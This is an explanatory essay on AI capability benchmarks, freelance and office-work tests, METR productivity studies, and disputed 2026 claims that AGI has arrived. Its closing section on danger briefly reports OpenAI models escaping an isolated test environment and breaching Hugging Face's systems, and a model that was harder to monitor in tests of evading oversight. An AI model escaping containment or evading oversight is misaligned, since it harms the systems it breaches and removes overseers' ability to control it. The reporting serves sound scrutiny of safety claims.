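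Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 model set-ups on routine office chores, such as finding a sales total in a database or pulling figures out of a spreadsheet. A set-up's ranking on standard benchmarks was a poor guide to how well it did the chores, and newer versions of the Llama and Qwen models didn't always beat older ones. Roig works for a company that is promoting its own benchmark, and nearly all the models were free and are now old. Still, the chores are closer than exam questions to what many firms want from AI.

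### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI responded to such complaints with *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they are the mostly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, basing them on their own work. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager has to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a price list and a customer's request.

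Professionals compared a model's work with that of a human expert in the same occupation without being told which was which, though some could probably guess because Grok's responses occasionally included its name. On a subset of 220 tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons, so models seemed close to matching experienced professionals.

The same month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave nearly the opposite impression. Its team bought most of the 240 test projects from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects had taken 29 hours on average and cost about $630. The best AI agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on six of them, or 2.5%. Evaluators judged 46% of the agents' deliverables poor in quality and 36% incomplete. In one case, an agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for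 eight minutes.

### Why the first results differed

Three models took both tests. One of them, GPT-5, had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the freelance projects. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare the two with a third test, APEX-Agents, in which models do the work of bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
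|---|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Office documents | Short written answers | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals | Written by professionals, then made harder for models | Real freelance projects |
| Grading | Experts compare with human work | AI model applies a checklist | People compare with human work |
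| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length doesn't explain these differences well. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, but models get only middling scores on it. Models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success rates on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as human completion time rose. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician could write down quickly.

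Different grading standards probably don't explain the gap either. When other experts reviewed the GDPval comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they rated only about 29% of the losing work as bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest was usable, or even better than the human version. If GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons and 29% of those losses were unusable, then about 82% of its work was at least usable, which widens the gap with the 1.7% on the freelance projects.

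The harness accounts for some of the difference. According to Brand and Burnham, models in the first freelance trials had only an hour per project and little of the software they needed. The organisers later gave them more time and better software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%.

The kind of work better explains the gap between the two tests. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, which suit language models, while most of the freelance projects require pictures, sound or moving images. A model that can't reliably watch a video it has made can't tell that the video is too short. GDPval's requests are also carefully written and include everything a worker needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. But the freelance projects have complete briefs too, so this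 affects how well GDPval predicts office work more than it explains the gap.

### A fast rise in accepted projects

Mazeika and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that most valuable remote work was far beyond the agents they had tested, but this was soon out of date. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, gave models up to 24 hours per project and a computer with over 30 professional applications. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, slightly below the 16.1% that 新智元 reported. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 (Hinchcliffe, *The Looming Labor Cliff*, 2026). That is about 99 of the 240 projects, up from six just over a year earlier.

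Anthropic's comparison also gave 21.3% for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, that is a difference of about one project, which is too small to show that Opus is better at freelance work. Fable's lead over Astra is about 49 projects, far too many to be due to chance.

The two models' earlier scores gave no reason to expect such a large gap. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3 but completed only half as many freelance projects. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, correctly ranked Fable 5.2 higher, though Hinchcliffe notes that the two models' uncertainty ranges overlapped. The index did not indicate how large the difference in accepted work would be.

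Something similar happened when the Center for AI Safety tried to save money on grading. It built an AI judge that opened each deliverable and decided whether a client would accept it, and adjusted the judge until it agreed with people's overall pass rate for earlier models. On newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
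| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.90), so it was useful for choosing between them. But it would have badly misled a firm that wanted to know how much work it could hand over to them. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, although its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. Only someone who opened the 3D file would have noticed.

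A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 could do 41.3% of an office's work. In Hong's trial on Epoch AI's own tasks, the model fell short of the standard for an employee. Hong and colleagues had found that earlier models did better at well-defined jobs like data analysis than at open-ended ones that require judgment or learning a house style from examples. Epoch also drops tasks that models can do, so the remaining tasks make models look less useful than they are.

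### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

AI-written code can pass automated tests without being ready to use, even though programming ought to be where scores predict useful work best, since a computer can run the code and check the answer. The evaluation group METR has tested how well scores predict useful work by asking the people who maintain software projects whether they would accept an AI system's code. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. About 38% of the model's solutions passed the projects' automated tests, but none was ready to use without changes. Typical faults were missing documentation, too few new tests and code that other programmers would find hard to maintain.

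METR then tried this with the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which marks solutions to real programming problems by running automated tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. METR adjusted for the maintainers also rejecting some human-written changes that had originally been accepted. However, the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer could revise the code in response to the maintainer's comments. Some of the rejected code may have needed only a few minutes' work.

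METR also measured whether AI saved programmers time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

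That result is strong evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. It is much weaker evidence about other programmers, because these developers knew their code extremely well and so had less to gain from help. The tools they used are also now very old.

METR's follow-up was hard to run because by late 2025 many developers didn't want to work without AI, even for pay, and some withheld the tasks for which they most wanted it. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new recruits, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR considered the data unreliable and thought the true benefit was probably larger, since the missing tasks were likely to be those where AI helped most. The refusals are some evidence that AI is useful, although developers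 in the first trial had also believed it was helping them.

### Work inside an AI laboratory

AI companies can observe how well models do the companies' own research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated how often its agents completed, without help, the research tasks staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In October it was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users, so a single average would mislead a manager of either kind of work.

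The figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers kept back work they thought hopeless, the rate for all such work would be lower than 46%. But people usually trust agents with harder problems as the agents improve, so the doubling since March may understate the progress. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models and benefits from showing that they are useful, but it would be unlikely to commit that much computing power if researchers got nothing from it.

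Progress looks more impressive when measured by METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Yet OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two- to four-hour jobs they received, although the 27-hour figure alone would lead one to expect success at most of them.

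Part of the gap may arise because the two organisations time different people. When METR first measured time horizons in 2025, it found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in its code as the staff who maintained it. If the skilled people behind the 27-hour figure were similarly new to their tasks, a task that took them 27 hours would take an insider about 1.5 to 5.4 hours (27 ÷ 18 to 27 ÷ 5). Success about half the time on tasks that take an insider two to four hours would then roughly match METR's figure. This is only a rough check, because the ratio comes from a handful of problems at one organisation.

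The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the work itself. METR's tasks have answers that someone can check and instructions that don't depend on knowing the organisation, while a researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last week or the quirks of an internal system. The freelance projects give another reason not to use time horizons as a general measure. The length of a project hardly affected whether models succeeded, so the Center for AI Safety decided against calculating a time horizon for the projects.

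### From ability to economic value

If models were already doing a large share of valuable work unaided, productivity should be rising noticeably. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small for such a large boom because most of the money goes on imports. Even those gains don't show much about whether AI is useful, because building a data centre adds to GDP before any model runs there.

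In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why AI's abilities can advance far ahead of its economic effects. They separate inventing a method from building products with it, getting people to use the products, and reorganising work around them. Each takes time, and the last is often slowest. Factory owners gained little at first by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they rebuilt factories so that each machine had its own motor and could be placed wherever the work required. Patwardhan and colleagues make the same point about electricity and computers, and argue that this delay makes tests of ability useful because they can give a warning before economic statistics do.

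Reliability is another obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was good at identifying sepsis that somebody already suspected, when a warning was least useful.

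Even when most of a model's work is good, somebody has to find the part that isn't. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what this does to the time saved. A professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task in the 220-task subset, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes, which makes it 90 times as fast. But if the professional reviews every attempt and redoes the task whenever the model's version isn't good enough, the average time is

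model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, that comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the professional is only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. At win rates below about 28%, using the model makes the work slower. With the older GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the average task would have taken about 464 minutes.

The time spent checking limits the benefit from better models. By the same formula, if a model's work were always good enough but the professional still had to review it all, the average time would fall to 113.5 minutes. That is a speed-up of about 3.6 times, even though the model itself was 90 times as fast. To gain more than that, people would have to review faster or trust the model enough to check only some of its work. The calculation understates the benefit in one respect, because people often fix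 a flawed draft instead of starting again, but it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

Brand and Burnham expect that if models mastered these benchmarks, professionals would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. There are signs of a similar shift in the freelance market. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This doesn't prove that AI created the extra work, because clients may use AI for projects that were already bigger.

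Mazeika and colleagues give a reason to expect less delay than with electricity. Calculators replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the new jobs those people moved to. An AI system that could do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too. It might also help firms with the slow work of reorganising, for instance by putting their records in order. But it couldn't decide on a hospital's behalf who should be responsible for a wrong diagnosis, and hospitals may reasonably wait until that is settled before they rely on it.

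Productivity growth can be low even when models are very able, so it is a poor measure of their ability. It is a better measure of the economic value they have produced so far, although the figures arrive late and don't separate the effects of AI from everything else in the economy.

### Measures of value are benchmarks too

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index apply the practical-value view, but their makers still had to choose tasks and a scoring rule. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that such choices are never neutral, because tests reflect their creators' priorities and then shape what companies build. They also describe how the reward for a high score tempts companies to cheat. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the company's results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. Companies have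 the same incentive to cheat on tests made of paid work.

The scoring rule can change how AI systems rank. In the first results on the Remote Labor Index, Grok 4 completed about five projects and GPT-5 about four, so Grok ranked higher. But the projects GPT-5 completed had cost clients $1,180 in total, while Grok's had cost $858. A supporter of the practical-value view who measured value by market price would have ranked GPT-5 above Grok. Manus ranked first on both measures, though the 2.5% of projects it completed made up only 1.2% of the total price of all projects.

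GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out a lot of valuable work. GDPval excludes manual labour and tasks that require people to talk to each other or draw on extensive unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, teamwork and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. There are good reasons for these exclusions, because such work is hard to score fairly. But people are paid to do it, and a model could score 100% on either benchmark without being able to do it.

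These results weaken the strongest form of the practical-value view, the claim that looking at useful work avoids arguments about what a test measures. In February 2026, the best models could do 74%, 30% or 4% of "economically valuable" work, depending on which researchers chose the tasks. Looking at useful work still has a clear advantage for practical decisions. A design studio can learn more from 240 freelance projects than from an index of exam-style tests, and the test makers' choices are easier to judge when the tasks are recognisable jobs.

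The evidence for the test view is better than its critics often suggest. Broad sets of tests do track general progress, and the models with the highest scores are usually among the most useful. But the scores fail to predict how much work a model can do without help. The test view doesn't require them to, since a score could measure intelligence accurately even if that intelligence were of little use to employers. However, companies that announce record scores usually expect customers and investors to take them as a sign of useful work, and a ten-point rise on a test doesn't correspond to a fixed number of hours saved.

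## What a claim about AI capability should state

In September 2026, two executives announced the arrival of AGI without giving a threshold that anyone else could check. On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on GPT-6 Astra by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

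### What Brockman and Huang left out

Brockman was fairly cautious in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said people have their own definitions. He expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold for AGI. A poll could check that prediction, but it would only show how people use the term. Turing thought it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think, and the same objection applies here.

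Huang was not at all cautious in saying that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. His post also promised 400,000 more Nvidia processors, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence, though they don't make him wrong. In March he had at least accepted a test, whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company, but Roytburg notes that his September post didn't mention it.

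The Next Web also reports that Brockman relied on one of OpenAI's definitions of AGI, systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the Australian outlet Information Age that this phrase doesn't specify which humans the systems are smarter than, at what, under what conditions, or with what tools or memory. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident someone would find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure would refute a claim that Astra matches every human ability, but not what Brockman and Huang said, because neither specified how many failures an AGI may have.

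### Comparing Astra with older tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, including Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The Society's evidence for the imitation game came only from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other qualities that researchers associate with general intelligence.

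The scores OpenAI did publish for Astra varied widely. It got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Supporters and critics of the AGI claim could each quote a score that favors their view. Because the tests differ in difficulty, the scores don't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at using a computer.

Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and check it. The AGI Society used this case to argue that one AI system may not have all the abilities that several have between them.

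The distinction matters because generality is supposed to be a property of a single system. A company could reasonably say that its models together can do a wide range of work, and customers with access to all of them might not care which model did what. But in September OpenAI was selling access to Astra, not to the model that had produced the proposed proof.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

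Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus referred to ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. They had proposed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

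Marcus and Brundage chose the tasks and the pass mark before Astra existed, so they couldn't have adjusted either to suit its results. Some tasks are easier to judge than others. Two judges would probably agree about whether a system had mastered a video game but could easily disagree about a screenplay. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence that it could do the video game task, although those games are much simpler than most commercial ones.

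Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Marcus had earlier helped write a definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult, and hardly any well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. This objection would be decisive if completing eight of the ten tasks were the minimum for AGI, but Marcus and Brundage offered it as strong evidence. An Olympic medal is strong evidence that someone is fit, yet most fit people don't have one. Similarly, a system could fail the test and still be AGI.

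### What depended on the definition

For several years, a declaration of AGI could have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Public reports indicate that OpenAI at first decided for itself whether it had reached AGI.

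In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had since agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That wording leaves room for argument, because nobody can observe profits that a system could make but hasn't. The threshold also came from OpenAI's promises to investors, so a smaller promise would have lowered it even if the systems were no more intelligent.

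Fletcher and Khan (2026) argue in *Pathways to AGI* that a threshold like this changes both companies' incentives even if the technology stays the same. It may reward them for delaying a declaration or being vague about what a system can do.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Scientific American asked how the experts would decide that a system had reached human-level intelligence. The experts may never have to decide, because the companies changed the terms again six months later.

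Microsoft (2026) announced new terms in April, under which its licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. That is the natural reading, although the companies haven't said publicly whether the expert panel still has a role.

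Brockman's September remarks about the AGI era therefore probably had no effect on the contract. A formal declaration in March would have gone to the panel. The AGI label may still matter to investors. Information Age reports that OpenAI, which was worth more than $852 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh suggested that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

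### Judging the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a method for judging whether a definition of AGI could settle a public dispute. An evaluator rates the definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- Testability: competent people could agree on whether a system had met the definition, and it would be possible for a system to fail.
- Generality: the definition requires breadth, and nobody can quietly change the range of tasks after seeing the results.
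- Autonomy: the definition makes clear whether a system must set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts. Either answer is acceptable.
- Comparison: the definition names the standard a system has to reach, such as that of a median adult or an expert.
- Stability: the rule keeps the same meaning over time, and any changes apply only to future results.

The evaluator also records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may revise the rule. The evaluator doesn't score these facts, because people with a financial interest in a definition may still have written a good one. The evaluator also doesn't add the ratings into a total, which would hide where a definition is weak.

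The framework's author rated five kinds of definition:

| Definition of AGI | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
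| Matches a well-educated adult's range of mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learns new skills efficiently | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Performance-based definitions did worst because they let the person making the claim choose the test. Someone who wants to announce AGI can pick tasks that a system already does well and compare it with whichever humans it beats. The economic definition, from OpenAI's charter, did somewhat better because it at least makes human workers the comparison. But it doesn't specify which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed or what it may cost. DeepMind's levels rate a system's performance separately from the breadth of its abilities, and treat autonomy as a further question.

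The author then applied the definitions to a typical claim, that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. A performance-based definition could support the claim if people accepted the choice of tasks. The economic definition could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and the other three did not support it. The phrase "well-educated adult" makes the claim sound more demanding than it is. Outperforming such a person on many tasks is much easier than matching the full range of their abilities, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues require.

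Those verdicts relied on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and at least one should be reconsidered. The best entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition solved about 24% of a private set of puzzles, whereas Astra scored close to the maximum on the newer ARC-AGI-3. Under the definition based on learning, the case for AGI is now much stronger.

The ratings are also one person's judgement, and nobody has tested whether other evaluators would agree. The author combined popular statements to create the performance-based definition in the table, so some of its vagueness comes from that process. Mollick's definition would probably earn a better rating because it specifies most human experts as the comparison and limits the tasks to those done on a computer. This suggests that performance-based definitions can be improved by adding the missing details.

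### Whether to drop AGI as a goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a research goal, even if it were better defined. They argue that the shared term makes researchers appear to agree on a goal when they don't, and that it encourages bad science because an experiment with a vague aim is hard to refute. They also object to presenting choices about what matters as purely technical, and give Legg and Hutter's universal measure as an example.

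They also criticize how the field chooses its goals. Money or luck can make a goal popular even if it has little merit, as when researchers compete for the top score on a benchmark that poorly reflects real use. The promise of a general system lets developers put off deciding what it is for. Because pursuing AGI takes enormous computing power, a few rich companies set the direction and leave out most of the people and disciplines it will affect.

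Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to involve more people in choosing them. Instead of trying to build AGI, for example, a team could try to warn hospitals of sepsis before a doctor suspects it, with few enough false alarms that staff still respond. Other researchers could then check whether the team had succeeded.

They concede that they can't rule out keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better, but they think a single unifying goal conflicts with having many specific ones. They also expect the words "general" and "intelligence" to encourage hype however carefully researchers define them.

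Another reply is that a vague term can still guide research. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, when AI was out of favour, people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines. The idea of AGI brought together researchers who wanted to try, and they could work towards it without agreeing on what would count as achieving it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues come close to accepting this. They suggest that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings, which is at least as vague as AGI. Their argument is therefore stronger against announcements like Huang's than against researchers' ambitions, because people can work toward a vague goal even if they can't show that they have reached it.

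### Claims about danger

Neither general test scores nor practical value is enough to judge whether a system is dangerous. A harmful ability may have no market value, so a measure of valuable work would not count it. A test of general intelligence could miss it too, since a system might do badly at unfamiliar games and still know a lot about how to spread a disease.

Low use doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. A year of customer records might therefore show no attacks, even though anyone who stole the model or got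 round its refusals could use the ability.

AI models can also cause harm before they have any customers. According to Axios, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment in July and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one could have foreseen this from figures for sales or time saved, because the models were still in testing.

Danger also calls for a different reading of success rates. Suppose that an AI agent succeeds in 1% of its attempts to break into a company's network. An employee who failed 99% of the time would be useless. But if an attacker can make 300 independent attempts without being stopped, the chance that at least one succeeds is

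1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. Real attempts are rarely independent, and a company may notice the early ones, so the true figure could be much lower. Even so, an average score that looks harmless can conceal a serious threat.

A claim that a system is safe has to state how many attempts the testers made, whether they switched off the model's refusals, and how hard they tried to bring out any dangerous ability. "Testers found no dangerous ability" means little if they made ten attempts with every safeguard on. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, which gives outsiders another reason to want these details.

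*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a definition meant to trigger precautions should do so early and accept some false alarms, while one meant to settle a public dispute has to avoid them. Waiting for experts to agree that AGI has arrived would therefore be a poor safety rule. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no laboratory had solved monitoring and alignment (making models reliably act as people intend) well enough to continue at top speed for much longer. His argument doesn't depend on whether Astra counts as AGI.

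### Rewriting "AGI has arrived"

Huang's sentence could be replaced with several narrower claims that people can check. One of them might use ARC Prize's test of Astra:

| Detail | What the claim would state |
|---|---|
| System | GPT-6 Astra, as tested in September 2026 |
| Harness | An adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations |
| Tasks | The turn-based games in ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions |
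| Comparison group | Members of the public who finished each level |
| Result | 99.9%, against 62.7% in the standard harness |
| Cost | About $19,000 for the whole run |
| Human help | None reported during play |
| Who chose the tasks | The ARC Prize foundation |
| Inference beyond the tasks | Astra can learn other unfamiliar tasks about as efficiently as people |

The rows above the last one describe a repeatable test. The last row is a prediction and needs its own evidence. The games' fixed rules and definite goals make them a limited guide to many jobs. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had already complained in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims of AGI confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

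A second claim, about paid work, could cite Astra's score of 20.8% on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index. It should state that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI chose the projects, that Astra's work was compared with freelancers' finished work, and that the figure comes from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. Readers could then infer that Astra can do about a fifth of similar freelance work without help, but not that it can do a fifth of all jobs.

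A claim about AI capability should state how much human help the model needed, which is easy to leave out. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. The claim that the model can move playlists would be true, but it would mislead anyone who hoped to save time.

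The cost of a task is also different from the price of a model. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, gives Astra's price as $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million tokens of output. At that price, a job that takes 200,000 tokens of output costs $10 for the output alone, and one that takes two million costs $100. Failed attempts cost money too. If a user keeps trying until one attempt is good enough, the average cost of an acceptable result is

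(cost of AI per attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose that each attempt by an AI system costs $10 and checking it takes $40 worth of someone's time. Each acceptable result then costs $250 on average at a success rate of 20%, and $62.50 at 80%. A freelancer who charges $150 would be cheaper than the system at the 20% rate but more expensive at the 80% rate, so a buyer needs to know the success rate, the cost and the amount of human help together.

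Readers also need to know which results are missing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch results left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly, but it matters because OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. Willison noticed that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published score on ARC-AGI-3 at the time, so Astra's 99.9% couldn't show how far ahead of that rival it was.

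Anyone who still wants to use the term AGI can add it after the evidence, along with a definition. By Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI arrived with the first large language models, years before Astra. By the definition in OpenAI's charter, completing about a fifth of a set of freelance projects counts against calling a system AGI, although those projects are only a small part of the economy. ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns. After the foundation tested Astra, its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for AGI wasn't there yet.
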